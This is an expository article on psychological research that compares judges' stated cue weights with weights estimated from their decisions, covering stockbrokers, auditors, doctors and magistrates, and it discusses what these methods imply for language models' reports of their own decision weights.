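# What research on human judges' reports of their own cue weights implies for AI self-reports

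## How a judge's weights are measured and compared with what the judge says

Self-insight research, a branch of the psychology of judgment, compares a statistical model fitted to a person's decisions with the person's own description of how they decide. Psychologists have made this comparison since about 1960 for doctors, stockbrokers, magistrates and others. The usual summary is that people overstate the importance of minor considerations and understate their reliance on a few major ones, though later work traced part of that gap to how it was measured. Researchers have recently begun to make the same comparison for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

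In this literature, a judge is anyone who makes a judgment, in a court or elsewhere. A cue is a piece of information in a case that the judge may use, such as a patient's age or an applicant's income. The judge's policy is the way the judge combines cues into a judgment, and researchers usually describe it by giving each cue a weight. They estimate captured weights from the judge's judgments and collect stated weights by asking the judge. Self-insight is the agreement between the two sets of weights.

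The reasons for checking a judge's account are mostly practical. A trainee who learns from an expert's description will learn the wrong policy if the description is inaccurate, and anyone who reviews decisions for fairness needs to know what they were based on. Checking also matters in disputes. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a re-enactment of negotiations over a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Negotiators from both sides rated 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues, then stated their own weights and those of a counterpart. They were confident that they understood each other's policies, but they were wrong. When someone's stated weights don't match their decisions, the other side tends to suspect a hidden motive, although the person may just have described their policy badly.

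### From the lens model to policy capturing

The method comes from Egon Brunswik's work on perception. People judge how far away a hill is from cues, such as haze and the apparent size of a tree on the slope, and each cue is only imperfectly related to distance. Brunswik's lens model places the cues, like a lens, between the true state of affairs and the perceiver's estimate. His student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes that work as the precursor of much policy capturing. According to *Error Parsing* (Hall and Oppenheimer, 2015), Hammond first applied the model to clinical psychologists' estimates of IQ from Rorschach inkblot test results.

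Both sides of the lens take the same mathematical form. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a judge who sees cues $X_1,\dots,X_k$ gives the rating

$$Y_s=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{s,j}X_j+\varepsilon_s$$

where $\beta_{s,j}$ is the weight the judge gives to cue $j$ and $\varepsilon_s$ is whatever the weighted sum misses. A second equation, with its own weights $\beta_{e,j}$, relates the same cues to the true outcome $Y_e$. The correlation between judgment and outcome, which the literature calls achievement, then breaks down as

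$$r_a=G\,R_e R_s+C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and $R_s$ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own equation. $G$ is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their errors. Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 task environments from 78 papers and found an average $r_a$ of .55 and an average $R_s$ of .80.

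Self-insight concerns only the judge's side, so measuring it requires the judge's equation but not $G$ or $r_a$. A doctor can weigh symptoms badly and describe those weights perfectly, or weigh them well without knowing how. $R_s$ still matters, because a correlation of .80 leaves roughly a third of the variance in the ratings unexplained by the equation. The captured weights are estimated from noisy behaviour and so contain error too.

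Policy capturing means estimating that one equation. The researcher shows the judge many cases whose cues vary, records a judgment for each, and regresses the judgments on the cues. (Some researchers call this "judgment analysis", and the two terms were long synonyms, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).) Much of the method's later form comes from Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rated them all again some days later. The linear equation correlated .948 with the first judge's ratings and .829 with the second's. The repeat ratings showed how much of the remaining variance was due to unreliability. After Hoffman allowed for this, the equation accounted for essentially everything systematic in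 the first judge's ratings but missed 17.7% of the variance in the second's, which meant that the second judge was doing something systematic that a weighted sum did not express.

Hoffman also proposed converting the regression coefficients into relative weights that add up to one:

$$w_j=\frac{\beta_j r_j}{R^2}$$

where $r_j$ is the plain correlation between cue $j$ and the judgments. If the cues do not correlate with one another, $\beta_j$ equals $r_j$ and the relative weight becomes a squared coefficient divided by $R^2$. Two cues with coefficients of .6 and .3 then have relative weights in the ratio four to one, where the coefficients stand at two to one. Both are legitimate descriptions of the same judge, and the choice between them changes how flat the judge's stated weights will look beside them.

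### Choices between two options

Many recent studies ask for a choice between two options instead of a rating. Linear regression does not suit an outcome that is either A or B, so researchers model the probability of the choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, whose judges are language models, fit a logistic regression to the differences between the options:

$$P(\text{choose } a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_i w_i d_i\right)},\qquad d_i=\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

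Each $d_i$ is the advantage of option $a$ over option $b$ on one cue, as a fraction of that cue's full range. Suppose the weight on floor area is 2, and two flats differ only in area, one having the largest in the set and the other the smallest. The odds of choosing the larger flat are then $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1.

These coefficients reflect both a judge's policy and how consistently the judge applies it. Applying the same policy more consistently makes all the coefficients larger, so only their relative sizes describe the policy. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, deal with this by fitting a separate parameter for consistency and keeping the weights between −1 and 1. Their participants chose between homes or films that differed on nine attributes. Each made 100 choices in one sitting, because simulations had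 shown that the fitting needed about that many.

### Which cases to show

The weights also depend on which cases the judge sees. In an orthogonal design, the researcher constructs a set of cases in which the cues are uncorrelated, so that each cue's contribution can be measured separately. The simplest such design uses every combination of cue values, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes a study by Paul Slovic in which stockbrokers judged companies on 11 cues with two levels each. Slovic used a balanced subset of 128 of the 2,048 possible combinations, which required him to assume that no three or more cues interacted to any important degree.

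Correlated cues make a judge's weights hard to measure. In one of Hoffman's examples, a judge's ratings correlate .40 with one cue and zero with another, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. Regression gives the cues coefficients of .80 and −.57, and the second would be −.57 even if the judge never saw that cue. Hoffman's relative weights fix this particular case by giving the cues weights of 1 and 0. But John and Edwards list several other measures of importance in use, all of which agree when cues are uncorrelated and can contradict one another when they are correlated. They considered it an open question which measure is psychologically right.

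Brunswik would have disliked the orthogonal solution because he argued for representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) defines this as sampling cases at random from the judge's environment, or constructing cases that preserve its properties. According to *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998), the underlying rule is that one may generalise only to the circumstances one has sampled. Doherty and a colleague came close to this design in the 1970s when they studied how 16 managers of insurance agencies hired staff. The company supplied 360 real case files, and the managers judged profiles made from 200 of them. Each profile had 66 cues, which was realistic but made it very hard to tell how much weight any single cue had.

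Neither design is clearly better for testing self-insight. Orthogonal cases give cleaner captured weights, but they include combinations that rarely occur, such as the biggest house at the lowest rent, and a judge may handle those differently from ordinary cases. If the judge then describes the policy they use for ordinary cases, the stated and captured weights can disagree without either being wrong.

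### What a good fit does not establish

A fitted equation can predict judgments without describing the thinking behind them. Hoffman pointed out that if $J=X+Y$ predicts a judge's ratings with 95% accuracy, then so does $J=\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$, because the two expressions are equal for positive values. The first looks like simple addition and the second like a complicated procedure, but no number of ratings can show which one the judge used. Hoffman called a fitted equation a "paramorphic" representation of judgment, borrowing the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystals, just as judgments that fit the same equation can come from different mental processes.

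One counselling psychologist told an interviewer that some personality scales counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. A model built from that description correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings of sociability, while a plain weighted sum of the scales reached .91. The better fit does not prove that the psychologist was adding up weighted scales. Morris and colleagues tested several rules against each other and found that a full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants. Others relied on a single attribute or gave equal weight to all the attributes they used.

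*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes the comparison of measured and stated weights as two attempts to recover the judge's policy, one by the statistician and one by the judge. Either attempt can fail, so a poor match does not by itself show poor self-insight.

### Collecting the stated weights

In Hoffman's procedure, still the best known, the judge divides 100 points among the cues to show their relative importance. His judges were rarely very confident in their statements about relative importance, but they understood the task easily and commonly reported satisfaction with the procedure and confidence in it, no matter how complex they thought their own method was. A judge who thinks a weighted sum misdescribes their method cannot say so in this format.

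John and Edwards list the alternatives. Judges can rate each cue on a scale such as 1 to 10. They can give the least important cue 10 points and score the others in proportion, or pick the more important cue from every pair. They can also just rank the cues, but then the researcher has to convert the ranks into weights. One common method gives five ranked cues weights of 33, 27, 20, 13 and 7, whatever proportions the judge had in mind. John and Edwards suspected, though they knew of no test, that dividing points has a milder problem of the same kind because it draws attention to the differences between weights rather than their ratios, which are what matter.

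Morris and colleagues had participants rate each attribute separately, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". The researchers asked separately whether more of the attribute made an option better or worse. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a judge can call every cue important. When a judge instead divides 100 points among the cues, giving more to one means giving less to another.

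### Putting a number on self-insight

The most common index is the correlation between a judge's stated and captured weights across the cues. A hypothetical loan officer illustrates what this correlation does and doesn't measure. In this example, the captured weights are the absolute values of regression coefficients, and both sets of weights are on a scale that adds up to 100.

| Cue | Captured weight | Stated weight |
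|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 35 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 25 |
| Years in current job | 10 | 18 |
| Savings | 6 | 12 |
| Age | 4 | 10 |

Both columns average 20. The captured weights differ from that average by 40, 0, −10, −14 and −16, and the stated weights by 15, 5, −2, −8 and −10. The products of the paired differences sum to 892. The squared differences sum to 2,152 for the captured weights and 418 for the stated weights, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 948. The correlation is 892/948, or .94.

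The correlation is this high even though the officer puts income at 35 when it carries 60, and gives the three smallest cues 40 points between them when they carry 20. This is a fairly strong case of overstating minor cues, but it barely lowers the correlation because the officer has the order of the weights right and their relative spacing roughly right. A correlation doesn't measure how large the differences between the weights are. John and Edwards give the extreme case: weights of .9999 and .0001 correlate perfectly with weights of .5001 and .4999, although the first pair describes a judge who relies almost entirely on one cue and the second a judge who uses both about equally. Hall and Oppenheimer make a related criticism of the lens model's own statistics, which is that judges with very different sizes of error can have identical correlations.

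Two simple additional measures would show how the loan officer's stated weights differ from the captured ones. The first is the average absolute difference between the columns, which is 10 points per cue. The second is the slope of a line fitted to predict stated weights from captured weights. A slope of 1 would mean no flattening, but here it is .41, so each extra point of captured weight predicts less than half a point of stated weight. Morris and colleagues do report an absolute error alongside their correlations.

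Another approach is to test how well the stated weights predict the judge's ratings. The researcher puts the stated weights into the equation, computes a rating for every case, and correlates these ratings with the judge's actual ones. The captured weights set the upper limit on this correlation. In the example, if the cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, ratings from the stated weights correlate .91 with ratings from the captured weights. For an officer with an $R_s$ of .80, ratings from the stated weights would therefore correlate about .73 with the officer's actual ratings.

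Inaccurate weights can also predict judgments well, especially when cues are correlated. If higher scores are always better for the applicant and every pair of cues correlates .5, the .91 rises to .97. Five equal weights, which require no insight into how the judge weighs the cues, would score .69 with uncorrelated cues and .92 with these correlated ones. A predictive score should therefore be compared with the equal-weights score. John and Edwards report a study by Cook and Stewart that allows this comparison. For applicants for financial aid described by three cues, stated weights accounted for 74% of the variance in judgments on average, against 80% for fitted weights and 62% for equal ones. With seven cues, in a graduate admissions task, the figures were 53%, 66% and 39%. Stated weights clearly carried information, but they fell further short of the fitted ones in the task with more cues.

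### Asking a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the network's internal parameters and so changes how it responds. Engineers also call these parameters weights, but they are not cue weights. The context window is the text the model can use while producing a reply, including its own earlier replies in the same conversation. A fresh context window contains none of the earlier conversation.

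Such a model can be a judge in the full sense above. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on example choices that followed random weights. They then had the models choose between new pairs of options, each pair in its own context window, and used the logistic equation to estimate the captured weights. To get the stated weights, they used almost the same prompt, including a pair of options, but told the model to withhold its decision and return a number from −100 to 100 for each of the five attributes. Allowing negative weights makes the correlation an even more lenient test. If captured weights are spread evenly over that range, a report that gets every sign right but gives every weight the same size will correlate about .87 with them.

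In the human studies, a person who has just made 100 choices remembers some of them and can infer plausible weights from those memories. The model can't do this because it makes its choices and reports its weights in separate context windows, so it has no record of the choices when it reports. But it could still give a correct answer without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieves like any other fact.

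## Stated weights against captured weights in expert judgment

People who say that experts overstate minor cues and understate major ones usually cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. Self-insight takes up very little of the review's nearly one hundred journal pages. Edwards (1971) introduced the review in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* and described its practical aim as getting researchers who compared people with the laws of probability to talk to those who fitted regressions to people's judgments.

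At that point, the evidence on self-insight came from a handful of small studies. Hoffman had looked closely at a few judges, Paul Slovic had studied two stockbrokers, and Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher had worked with students. These studies suggested a pattern but could not show how common or strong it was among professionals. Policy capturing spread quickly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, listed business managers, loan officers, auditors, military officers, literary critics, trout hatchery employees and US senators among the people whose decisions researchers had modelled. But the literature on self-insight is much smaller, because researchers can capture a policy without asking the judge to state one.

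Roger Shepard offered a plausible explanation for this flattening in *On Subjectively Optimum Selections among Multiattribute Alternatives* (1964). He suggested that people remember having attended to each factor at some point, but don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. If so, the flattening is a memory error that comes from adding up attention over many cases. A language model that reports in a fresh context window has no such memories, so any flattening in its reports must have another cause.

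### The stockbrokers

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) first asked a young broker, Broker A, for the smallest set of factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. Broker A picked 11, including dividend yield, the trend in profit margins and several features of the price chart, and gave an elaborate rationale for each. He and a colleague, Broker B, then rated 128 hypothetical companies on a nine-category scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it. They did the ratings at home over three weeks, and Broker A spent ten and a half hours on them.

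Only six of the 11 factors had a significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings. The largest effects came from near-term prospects, the price-earnings ratio and the quarterly trend in earnings. Slovic found the small number of significant factors especially noteworthy, given who had chosen the 11, and wondered whether using them all at once was too difficult.

The other five factors may still have affected the ratings. Six pairs of factors had significant joint effects, and a factor can matter in combination with another without mattering on average. Broker A regarded rising sales volume as a good sign when the line through the stock's recent lows was rising, and as a relatively bad one when that line was falling. Effects like these partly cancel when averaged over all the companies. The test could also miss small effects. Judging from the spread of Broker A's ratings and the share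 of variance that the significant effects explained, a factor had to move his average rating by roughly 0.3 of a category for the test to detect it.

After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how important each had felt. Slovic compared these stated weights with two sets of captured weights from the same ratings. The first set used the size of each factor's effect, which is how far the average rating moved when the factor changed, plus its significant joint effects. The second used the share of variance due to each factor, which depends on the square of the effect, as Hoffman's relative weights do.

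Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to his captured weights when measured by size of effect, and Broker B's were less accurate. Both brokers were far off when measured by share of variance, because the captured weights differed from one another much more sharply than the stated ones did. So whether Broker A described his weights very well or made them seem far too equal in this early study of expert self-insight depends on the index used.

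Slovic preferred the size of effect because he thought experts should have some insight into their own weighting. That may be a sensible way to choose an index, but it means we can't use the resulting match between stated and captured weights as evidence that the experts had insight.

Broker A's self-knowledge was uneven in another way. He called himself a technical analyst, who relies heavily on price and volume charts, and Broker B called himself a fundamentalist, who relies on balance sheets and income. The captured weights matched both descriptions. Yet Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who selected stocks in a similar way, and their ratings correlated only .32.

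Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of three of his joint effects and asked him to explain them. One graph showed that he preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Broker A replied that a high dividend compensates for poor earnings, whereas a promising company puts its money into growth. This explanation makes financial sense, but he gave it after seeing the graph, so it doesn't establish that he already knew about the pattern or that this reasoning had produced it.

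Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making*, extended the method to 13 stockbrokers and five graduate students, with eight factors per company. They reported an often-repeated finding that the longer a broker had been in the business, the less accurate his account of his own weights. Thirteen brokers are too few to establish this, though it may be that routine judgments become harder to describe as they become automatic. With 13 people, a correlation has to exceed about .55 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and brokers who started in different decades also differ in age and training. Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat the experiment as a "methodological illustration" because of the limits of the sample and the cases. The finding is little more than a reason to doubt that experience guarantees self-insight.

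An expert's stated weights may also describe a policy they intend to follow but fail to carry out. According to the 1977 review by Slovic and colleagues, people have trouble applying a rule consistently even after being told what it is, and Hammond, Berndt Brehmer and their colleagues had come to regard judgment as a skill, rather like a motor skill. Random slips would add noise without changing the relative weights. But if a broker means to use 11 factors and regularly runs out of attention after five or six, his captured weights will fall off more steeply than he intended, and his stated weights will correctly describe his aims but not his decisions.

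### Students, and seven ways of asking

*Subjective vs. Objective Description of Judgment Policy* (Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 1970) compared students' descriptions of their own judgment policies with the regression weights. As in other studies, the students described a more even use of the cues than their judgments showed. The study adds a case outside the professions but little about experts, who have had years to form a policy and often have to defend it to others.

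Asking judges to divide 100 points among the cues is unlikely to explain the whole gap between stated and captured weights. Cook and Stewart compared seven ways of asking in *A Comparison of Seven Methods for Obtaining Subjective Descriptions of Judgmental Policy* (1975), the study of financial aid and graduate admissions whose figures John and Edwards report. The methods gave much the same results, and none was clearly better than the rest. But all seven assume that a policy can be expressed as weights, so the comparison can't detect a problem that they share.

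Cook and Stewart's figures also give a rough estimate of how much people knew about their own weights. In the three-cue task, fitted weights explained 18 percentage points more of the variance in judgments than equal weights did, and stated weights explained 12 points more, or about two thirds of the gain from fitted weights. With seven cues, the gains were 27 points for fitted weights and 14 for stated weights, or about half. The judges therefore knew something about how they decided, but not enough for their reports to be a full account of it.

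It is less clear whether insight generally gets worse with more cues. Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, describes a theory by Hammond and colleagues that predicts it does. Tasks with more than five cues, correlated cues and low predictability should push people towards intuition, and people who judge intuitively should be less able to say how they did it. Tasks with two to four uncorrelated cues should encourage analysis and good insight. Schaefer also points out a weakness in some of the earlier support for this theory. Researchers had sometimes inferred that judges had insight because they applied their policies consistently, without measuring the insight separately, but a judge may apply a policy consistently and still be quite wrong about what it is.

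Some evidence falls at the favourable end of that scale. Participants in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) learned to predict an outcome from four cues and had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgments, contrary to earlier claims that people learn such tasks without insight. They were learning an artificial task in a laboratory, so their policies were new and simple.

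The form of a judge's policy matters as well as the number of cues. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) divided judges by whether their stated policies were essentially linear or made the meaning of one cue depend on another. For judges with linear policies, predictions from the stated weights correlated highly with predictions from the regression. Regression still reproduced the judgments best. The result suggests that some judges appear to lack insight because a list of weights can't capture their account of how they judge.

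### Auditors

The best results for experts come from auditing. Ashton (1974), in *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements*, gave 63 auditors descriptions of a company's payroll system. Each description answered six yes-or-no questions about safeguards, such as whether different people handled different stages of the payroll. The auditors rated the strength of the system and later divided 100 points among the questions. Ashton and Brown (1980), in *Descriptive Modeling of Auditors' Internal Control Judgments*, repeated the study with eight questions. Joyce (1976), in *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning*, instead asked auditors to plan how many hours to put into an audit.

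| Study | Auditors | Cues | Judgment | Average correlation of stated and captured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | 63 | 6 | Strength of payroll controls | .89 |
| Ashton and Brown | 31 | 8 | Strength of payroll controls | .86 |
| Joyce | 35 | 5 | Hours of audit work | .53 |

Correlations of .89 and .86 are well above what the usual summary of the field suggests, and Ashton and Brown got theirs with more cues than is favourable under Hammond's theory. The correlations show that these auditors generally knew which questions mattered most to them, but they don't rule out flattening, as the loan officer's .94 illustrated.

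The difference in self-insight between the tasks is harder to interpret. Auditors learn standard lessons about payroll controls, for example that the person who approves payments shouldn't also hand them out. They can apply these lessons to the cases and repeat them when asked for weights, so their stated and captured weights will agree whether or not they introspected. Consistent with this, self-insight was higher where auditors shared more of a common policy. Different auditors' ratings correlated .70 on average in Ashton's study, where self-insight was higher, and only .37 in Joyce's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only a few studies and their tasks differ in many other respects.

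It matters a good deal for language models, though, because a model has also read about auditing and could produce reasonable weights for a payroll judgment from general knowledge. Comparing the judge with an outside observer is one way to find out how much of the agreement between stated and captured weights general knowledge can explain.

### Doctors

Medical studies found less agreement. Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General Practitioners' Tacit and Stated Policies in the Prescription of Lipid Lowering Agents* (1995), asked 35 British family doctors how likely they would be to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to each of 130 imaginary patients. The researchers estimated each doctor's captured policy by regression and asked the doctors separately how much each piece of information mattered. The captured policies differed widely between doctors, and the doctors tended to say they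 used more cues than the regressions could detect.

Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues stated a blunter conclusion about specialists in the title of their 1986 paper, *Inability of Rheumatologists to Describe Their True Policies for Assessing Rheumatoid Arthritis*. "True" is a little strong for policies inferred by regression from judgments of paper patients, but the practical lesson is still that asking specialists is not a reliable way to learn their policies.

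A doctor can have good reason to call a cue important even when it has little or no captured weight. For example, a doctor may always check whether a patient is allergic to a drug. If at most one or two patients in the study are allergic, the regression will show almost no effect, even though an allergy would determine the doctor's decision whenever it occurred. "Important" can mean that a fact often changes the decision, or that it would change the decision if it took an extreme value. Captured weights measure something like the first meaning, and only for the range of cases in the study. If a questionnaire doesn't specify "in the cases you have just seen", the doctor has to choose which meaning to use when rating a cue's importance.

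### Bail and sentencing

In court, the official reasons for decisions can be very different from the factors that predict them. In *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, Ebbesen and Konečni (1975) had San Diego judges set bail for hypothetical defendants. The cases varied in criminal record, local ties, and the recommendations of the prosecution and the defence. Local ties, which the judges were supposed to consider, had a large effect. But in the real bail hearings the researchers observed, the prosecutor's recommendation was the dominant predictor, and local ties had little direct effect.

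A judge who claimed to weigh local ties heavily would therefore have shown good self-insight in the experiment but poor self-insight in the courtroom. The same difficulty applies to studies that gave doctors and stockbrokers constructed cases.

Konečni and Ebbesen's *An Analysis of the Sentencing System* (1982) examined felony sentencing in San Diego. Judges talked about many considerations, including the defendant's background and circumstances. In the court records, four factors predicted most of the sentences: the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's prior record, whether the defendant had been in custody before conviction, and above all the probation officer's recommendation.

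English magistrates also describe their bail decisions differently from how they seem to make them. Under the Bail Act 1976, they must consider the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's character, community ties and record of keeping to earlier bail. Magistrates typically say they weigh all the information in each case. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, observed 342 hearings in two London courts and found that a very short rule predicted the decisions better than a weighted sum of all the cues. In one court, the rule was that magistrates imposed restrictions if the prosecution, a previous court or the police had already requested or imposed them, and otherwise released the defendant unconditionally.

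These results make it likely that magistrates are wrong about how they decide, but there is another explanation. The prosecutor has also seen the file, and may ask for custody because the defendant has a bad record and no fixed address. If the magistrate reads the same file, weighs the same facts and usually reaches the same conclusion, the prosecutor's request will predict the outcome very well and the facts will add little to the prediction. The regression can't distinguish that magistrate from one who simply follows the prosecutor. To do that, researchers would have to find or construct cases in which the request and the facts favor different decisions, as Ebbesen and Konečni did in their hypothetical cases. Judges did respond to local ties in those cases, so they could use the information when someone presented it to them.

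The studies of brokers and auditors compare each person's decisions with that person's own stated weights, whereas Dhami's models describe the decisions of whole courts, made by many benches of magistrates. The court studies are therefore good evidence that a profession's description of its work can be much more elaborate than a rule that predicts the work, but weaker evidence about how well any particular magistrate understands their own decisions.

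### Flattened weights, unused cues and hidden cues

The phrase "poor self-insight" covers several different errors in these studies, and they need different evidence.

Flattening is an error of degree in which the judge uses all the cues roughly as claimed, but overstates the small weights and understates the large ones. The early studies report this error most often, and the 1971 review made it famous. It is also the error most sensitive to the choice of index, as Broker A's case shows. Many later studies report only correlations, which cannot show whether flattening occurred.

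Claiming to have used a cue that had no effect is a more serious error than exaggerating a cue's effect, at least for anyone reviewing decisions for fairness. An applicant whose bank says it considered their savings record will want to know whether the record made any difference. The family doctors and Broker A both appear to have made such false claims, and magistrates may well make them too. But researchers can usually show only that a cue's effect was too small to detect in the cases they had, so the number of cues they count as unused depends on the number of cases as well as on the judge. With more ratings, some apparent false claims would turn out to be exaggerations. The 100-point format encourages both errors, since a judge has to give a cue exactly zero to avoid claiming it.

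Judges may also hide a cue because they are embarrassed to admit using it. Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty tested this in *Social Desirability Response Bias as One Source of the Discrepancy between Subjective Weights and Regression Weights* (1986) and concluded that the wish to look good is one source of the gap. Arnold and Feldman had already found in *Social Desirability Response Bias in Self-Report Choice Situations* (1981) that people choosing between jobs understated how much pay influenced them and overstated more respectable attractions, such as the chance to use their skills.

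A much larger survey suggests the same thing, although it has no captured weights. Over about thirty years, Clifford Jurgensen asked more than 50,000 applicants to a Minnesota gas company to rank ten features of a job, and reported the results in *Job Preferences* (1978). Men ranked pay fifth on average and women ranked it seventh. When asked what mattered to other people like themselves, both put pay first. The applicants may have hidden their own interest in money because they were applying for a job, or they may equally have been honest about themselves and too cynical about everyone else.

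Even with captured weights, it is hard to tell why a judge understates pay. Pay tends to be a large cue in job choice, so a judge who flattens all weights will understate it, and so will a judge who finds it embarrassing. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs large cues that are respectable and small cues that are embarrassing. A judge who flattens weights will understate the large cues and overstate the small ones, while a judge who hides embarrassing cues will do the reverse.

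Unlike judges who make the other errors, a judge who hides a cue may have excellent self-insight, but comparing their stated and captured weights will make them look as if they lack it. Promising anonymity might change this judge's answer, but it wouldn't help one who has honestly misremembered.

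## How much of the gap the measurement itself produces

A judge who hides a cue states weights that really differ from the captured ones. But judges can also describe their policies accurately and still score badly, because the captured weights are wrong or because the two sets of weights are on different scales. Critics raised this problem early, and by 1978 John and Edwards had concluded that Slovic and Lichtenstein's verdict on self-insight was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been.

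Rakow usefully describes the statistician's model and the judge's report as two attempts to recover the same policy. Researchers usually treat the statistician's version as the truth and blame the judge for any difference. Rakow questions this. He took a formula that used seven cues to compute the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place, and analysed its output in the same way as the judgments of human participants. The regression found only five significant cues. A person who applied the formula and correctly reported using seven cues would therefore have looked like another judge who overstates the number.

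Judges' stated weights sometimes predict their choices better than regression weights do. John and Edwards describe a field study by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford in which 30 job seekers evaluated job descriptions, stated their weights, and later took real jobs. The stated weights gave the highest rank to the job the person took in 18 cases, compared with only nine for the regression weights. Neither figure is a clean measure of accuracy, because many of the jobs people wanted were gone before they could get an interview, but this affected both sets of weights.

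The best way to find out which attempt failed is to use a task whose true weights are known in advance. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, taught nine students to price diamonds by showing them 100 examples and giving the true price after each guess. The price formula gave the carat rating a weight of 400, cut 200, clarity 100 and colour 50. Prices computed from the students' stated weights had a median correlation of .94 with prices computed from the true weights. The correlation was .97 for weights inferred from the students' own guesses and .76 for equal weights.

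Three of the nine students, however, wrongly named cut as the most important attribute, although their guesses followed the taught formula well. The statistical analysis recovered their weights when they could not, so measurement problems can't explain every gap.

### Weights and squared weights

Suppose that three uncorrelated cues have regression coefficients of .6, .3 and .2. There are two common ways to turn these into percentages.

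| Cue | Coefficient | Share of the raw weights | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | .6 | 55% | 73% |
| Second | .3 | 27% | 18% |
| Third | .2 | 18% | 8% |

Each raw share is a coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients, 1.1. Each variance share is a squared coefficient divided by the sum of the squares, .49. Squaring makes large weights look larger and small ones smaller.

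A judge who truthfully reports weights of 55, 27 and 18 will therefore seem to overstate the minor cues if the researcher uses variance shares. The usual index of self-insight, the correlation between stated and captured weights, barely reveals the problem because it is still .995. But the slope of stated weights on captured weights is .54, where 1 would mean no flattening, so the judge appears to have flattened the weights by almost half despite reporting them accurately.

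Some of the original evidence has this problem. For uncorrelated cues, Hoffman's relative weights are these variance shares, and John and Edwards report that Summers and colleagues used the same kind of index in their study of students. The index probably produces at least part of the flattening in both studies.

Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) compared 13 stockbrokers' stated weights with the size of each factor's effect, so squaring can't explain their result. The brokers' average stated and captured weights correlated only .34, against .79 for the students. But these are correlations between group averages over just eight factors, so they are weak evidence of how well any one broker knew his own policy.

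This artefact applies fully to language models. Collecting a million more choices would make the estimates of 73% and 55% more precise, but wouldn't narrow the gap between them. Plunkett and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the model's reports with the coefficients. Anyone who scores a model's account against shares of variance should first check that the question asked for shares of variance, which is an odd thing to ask a person or a model.

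### Noise in both sets of weights

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, such as weights captured from two separate sets of ratings. Unreliable measurements correlate less with each other than the things they measure do. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{cc}\,r_{ss}}$$

where $r_{cc}$ is the reliability of the captured weights and $r_{ss}$ the reliability of the stated ones. If these are .7 and .6, a judge with perfect self-insight can expect a correlation of only $\sqrt{.7\times.6}$, or about .65.

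Stated weights are often measured less reliably than captured weights. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, repeat a point by Clare Harries and colleagues that judges usually state their weights once, after making hundreds of judgments, whereas the captured weights draw on all of those judgments. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, asked people for weights twice and found that rating each attribute separately gave more repeatable answers than dividing points among the attributes. Most of the classic studies had judges divide 100 points, which may have lowered the correlations between stated and captured weights.

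How much this matters varies from study to study. Ashton's auditors had an average correlation of .89, which is possible only if both sets of weights had reliabilities of roughly .79 or higher. Joyce's auditors averaged .53. If, for illustration, the reliabilities of their two sets of weights were .7 and .6, the corrected figure would be .82, and most of the difference between the two studies would disappear. To correct the figure properly, the researcher has to measure both reliabilities, for instance by splitting the cases into halves and by asking for the stated weights again on another day.

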